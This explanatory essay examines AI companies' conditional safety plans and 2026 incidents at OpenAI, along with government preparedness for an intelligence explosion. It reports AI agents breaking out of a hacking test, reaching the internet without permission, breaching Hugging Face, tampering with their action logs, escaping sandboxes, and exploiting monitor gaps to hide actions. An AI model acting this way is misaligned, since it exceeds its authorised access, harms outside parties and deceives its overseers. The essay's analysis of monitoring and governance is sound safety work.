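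Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals for itself, which it calls nonbinding, and will grade its own progress on them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, which had not yet arisen in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, according to its title page. Frequent revision lets a company use new evidence, but it also means outsiders cannot count on a particular clause still being there when it is needed.

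### What OpenAI had written down

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was rated "high" or lower, and had to stop if the rating was "critical", the highest level.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

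OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the closest it has come to publishing a conditional plan for an intelligence explosion. A model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If "several months" means four, AI will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone can confirm the sign. The plan therefore depends on recognising a superhuman research scientist, a judgement that could be as ambiguous as Anthropic's biological tests.

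Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, as long as it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because the company never stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

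### The summer of 2026

In July OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents a hacking test that each was meant to complete alone. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to research.

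In early August, while testing Astra, which was not involved in the attack, OpenAI found that it could not rule out the model having Critical ability in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model has this ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

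The press gave two explanations for the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required slower development. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause in training to the model that had escaped. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Each explanation is right about a different action. The framework explains the restrictions on Astra, and OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack.

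Even with Astra, OpenAI followed the rule loosely. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. Those controls were arguably the specified safeguards, in which case work that met them could continue. But in 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after it said that Astra might have reached that level, it was still rewriting the framework.

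On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, which it had been holding back. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release, though at first only a small group of testers would have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

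About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

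OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes this as part of the company's effort to pace development. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Action in 2026 | Written rule or improvised? |
|---|---|
| Cutting off research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Improvised after the attack |
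| Two-week pause in training | Improvised after the attack |
| Pausing Astra work that lacked the new controls | Written rule, loosely followed, with controls designed at the time |
| Holding the largest training run until 28 August | Mixed, since both the attack and the finding about Astra led to it |
| Releasing Astra once OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | Written rule |
| 11-day pause in September | Improvised after the escape |
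| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Fits the rule against release without adequate safeguards, though the decision followed other incidents |

The framework required OpenAI to review any safeguards that weren't working, but it didn't require the company to stop training when a model escaped.

### Adaptation or the lack of a plan?

The pauses are evidence that a company can respond well without a detailed plan. OpenAI twice stopped profitable work within days, though no law required it to. It also learned things that nobody could have written into a framework in 2025. It used the hardest tasks from the July test to build traps that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

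Some of the improvised measures also became a better conditional plan than the one they replaced. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check for unauthorised behaviour during all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The warning sign is fairly clear, the teams know they are responsible, and pausing one job causes little disruption. Even before any breach occurs, the monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work they check.

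Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every research run in which models used tools. It believes, from later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had not applied them to its own agents in that test. Most of the framework's requirements at the High threshold apply before release or large-scale internal use, and the attack began in a research test. A plan that covered research properly would have cost much less than the one OpenAI made afterwards.

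The repairs in August also didn't prevent the escape in September. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

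Learning from accidents works if people survive each accident and can finish the repairs before the next one. The two escapes came roughly two months apart, and the pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. If AI progress became ten times as fast and accidents became ten times as frequent, they would come about six days apart. Repairs would then take longer than the time between accidents unless AI sped them up too. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon. Even so, the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop for months while a rival caught up, which is the case that matters most, because it has never had to do that.

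### What governments would need to have ready

Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to be too fast for normal lawmaking. They therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, which amounts to a conditional plan for a whole state.

The first is visibility. AI companies use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them, so a company could automate most of its research without the public knowing. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to file standard reports on automated research. These would include how each company divides its research spending, which would help economists estimate r. Independent experts could also test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants.

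*Steering* means having ways to slow or redirect automated research. Governments could limit how fast capabilities grow, require certain tests to run on computers with no outside connection, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs. Countries could share incident reports, develop ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, and make clear how they would respond if another country started a rapid scale-up. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed steering powers could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

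The third priority, *adaptation*, means coping with what happens. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must make vaccines and give them to patients one by one. Governments would need emergency plans for events such as mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, and officials who can use AI safely to work faster. They would also need safeguards against misuse by the state, such as AI tools that help citizens detect and challenge unlawful acts. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want work on them to begin now.

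### What governments have

The existing rules deal mainly with documents. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Publication lets outsiders see what a company has promised. OpenAI's framework includes the words "halt further development", but in August readers had no way to check how much development had actually halted.

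According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. This gap is serious because an intelligence explosion would start with automated research, and the July attack also came from internal work. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose which ones.

There is less evidence that plans to steer AI development have held. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so companies can stop following it when it becomes expensive, just as they can with their own promises. An accord could still help if it led all the large companies to pause together, since each would then lose less by pausing.

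A state can keep a conditional promise more easily than a company can, because it can impose the same pause on every developer in its territory. In the invented example, this reduced the loss from 50 to 10. But a state cannot impose a pause on other states, so Chan and colleagues include verification among the things to prepare.

### Rehearsing an emergency

Chan and colleagues also recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and refer to exercises by RAND, the AI Futures Project and a group called Intelligence Rising. In a typical tabletop exercise, people play ministers, generals or company heads and respond to events that the organisers announce.

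An exercise of this kind can find faults in a plan. If the players discover that no official has the authority to shut down a data centre at night, they have found a real fault that someone can quickly correct. Success in a game is much weaker evidence that the plan would work. If ten games out of ten ended well, the true failure rate could still be about one in four, even if the games were perfectly realistic. The games can't be perfectly realistic, because the organisers have to decide how a superhuman AI would behave, and the players' choices will depend heavily on that decision.

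Games can test whether people know what to do, but they are a poor test of whether people would do it, which is where conditional plans tend to fail. A player loses nothing by agreeing to pause for six months, but a real chief executive who does so might lose the company's lead and then the job. The September pause, when OpenAI stopped real training and had AI agents attack its own defences, was a better rehearsal in this respect, though of a much smaller emergency.

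### After Wang's warning

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did in the next year would greatly affect the future. He warned that humanity might lose control of AI that improved itself, and thought the industry would probably have to take "meaningfully different actions" from those it was on course to take.

A conditional plan needs a sign to watch for and an action to take when it appears, and Wang's post included neither. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, similarly complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian called for an immediate halt to training new frontier models and for a negotiated deal with China.

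The political responses were mostly calls for action. Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a critic of the industry, wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the threat came from the people who control the technology.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. The pause would not depend on a danger sign, so nobody would have to agree on an ambiguous threshold, but Congress would have to accept all the drawbacks of a pause from the start. Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.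 If he is right and the bill passed in the eleventh month, the new agency would have about four weeks to hire inspectors and find out what the companies were training.
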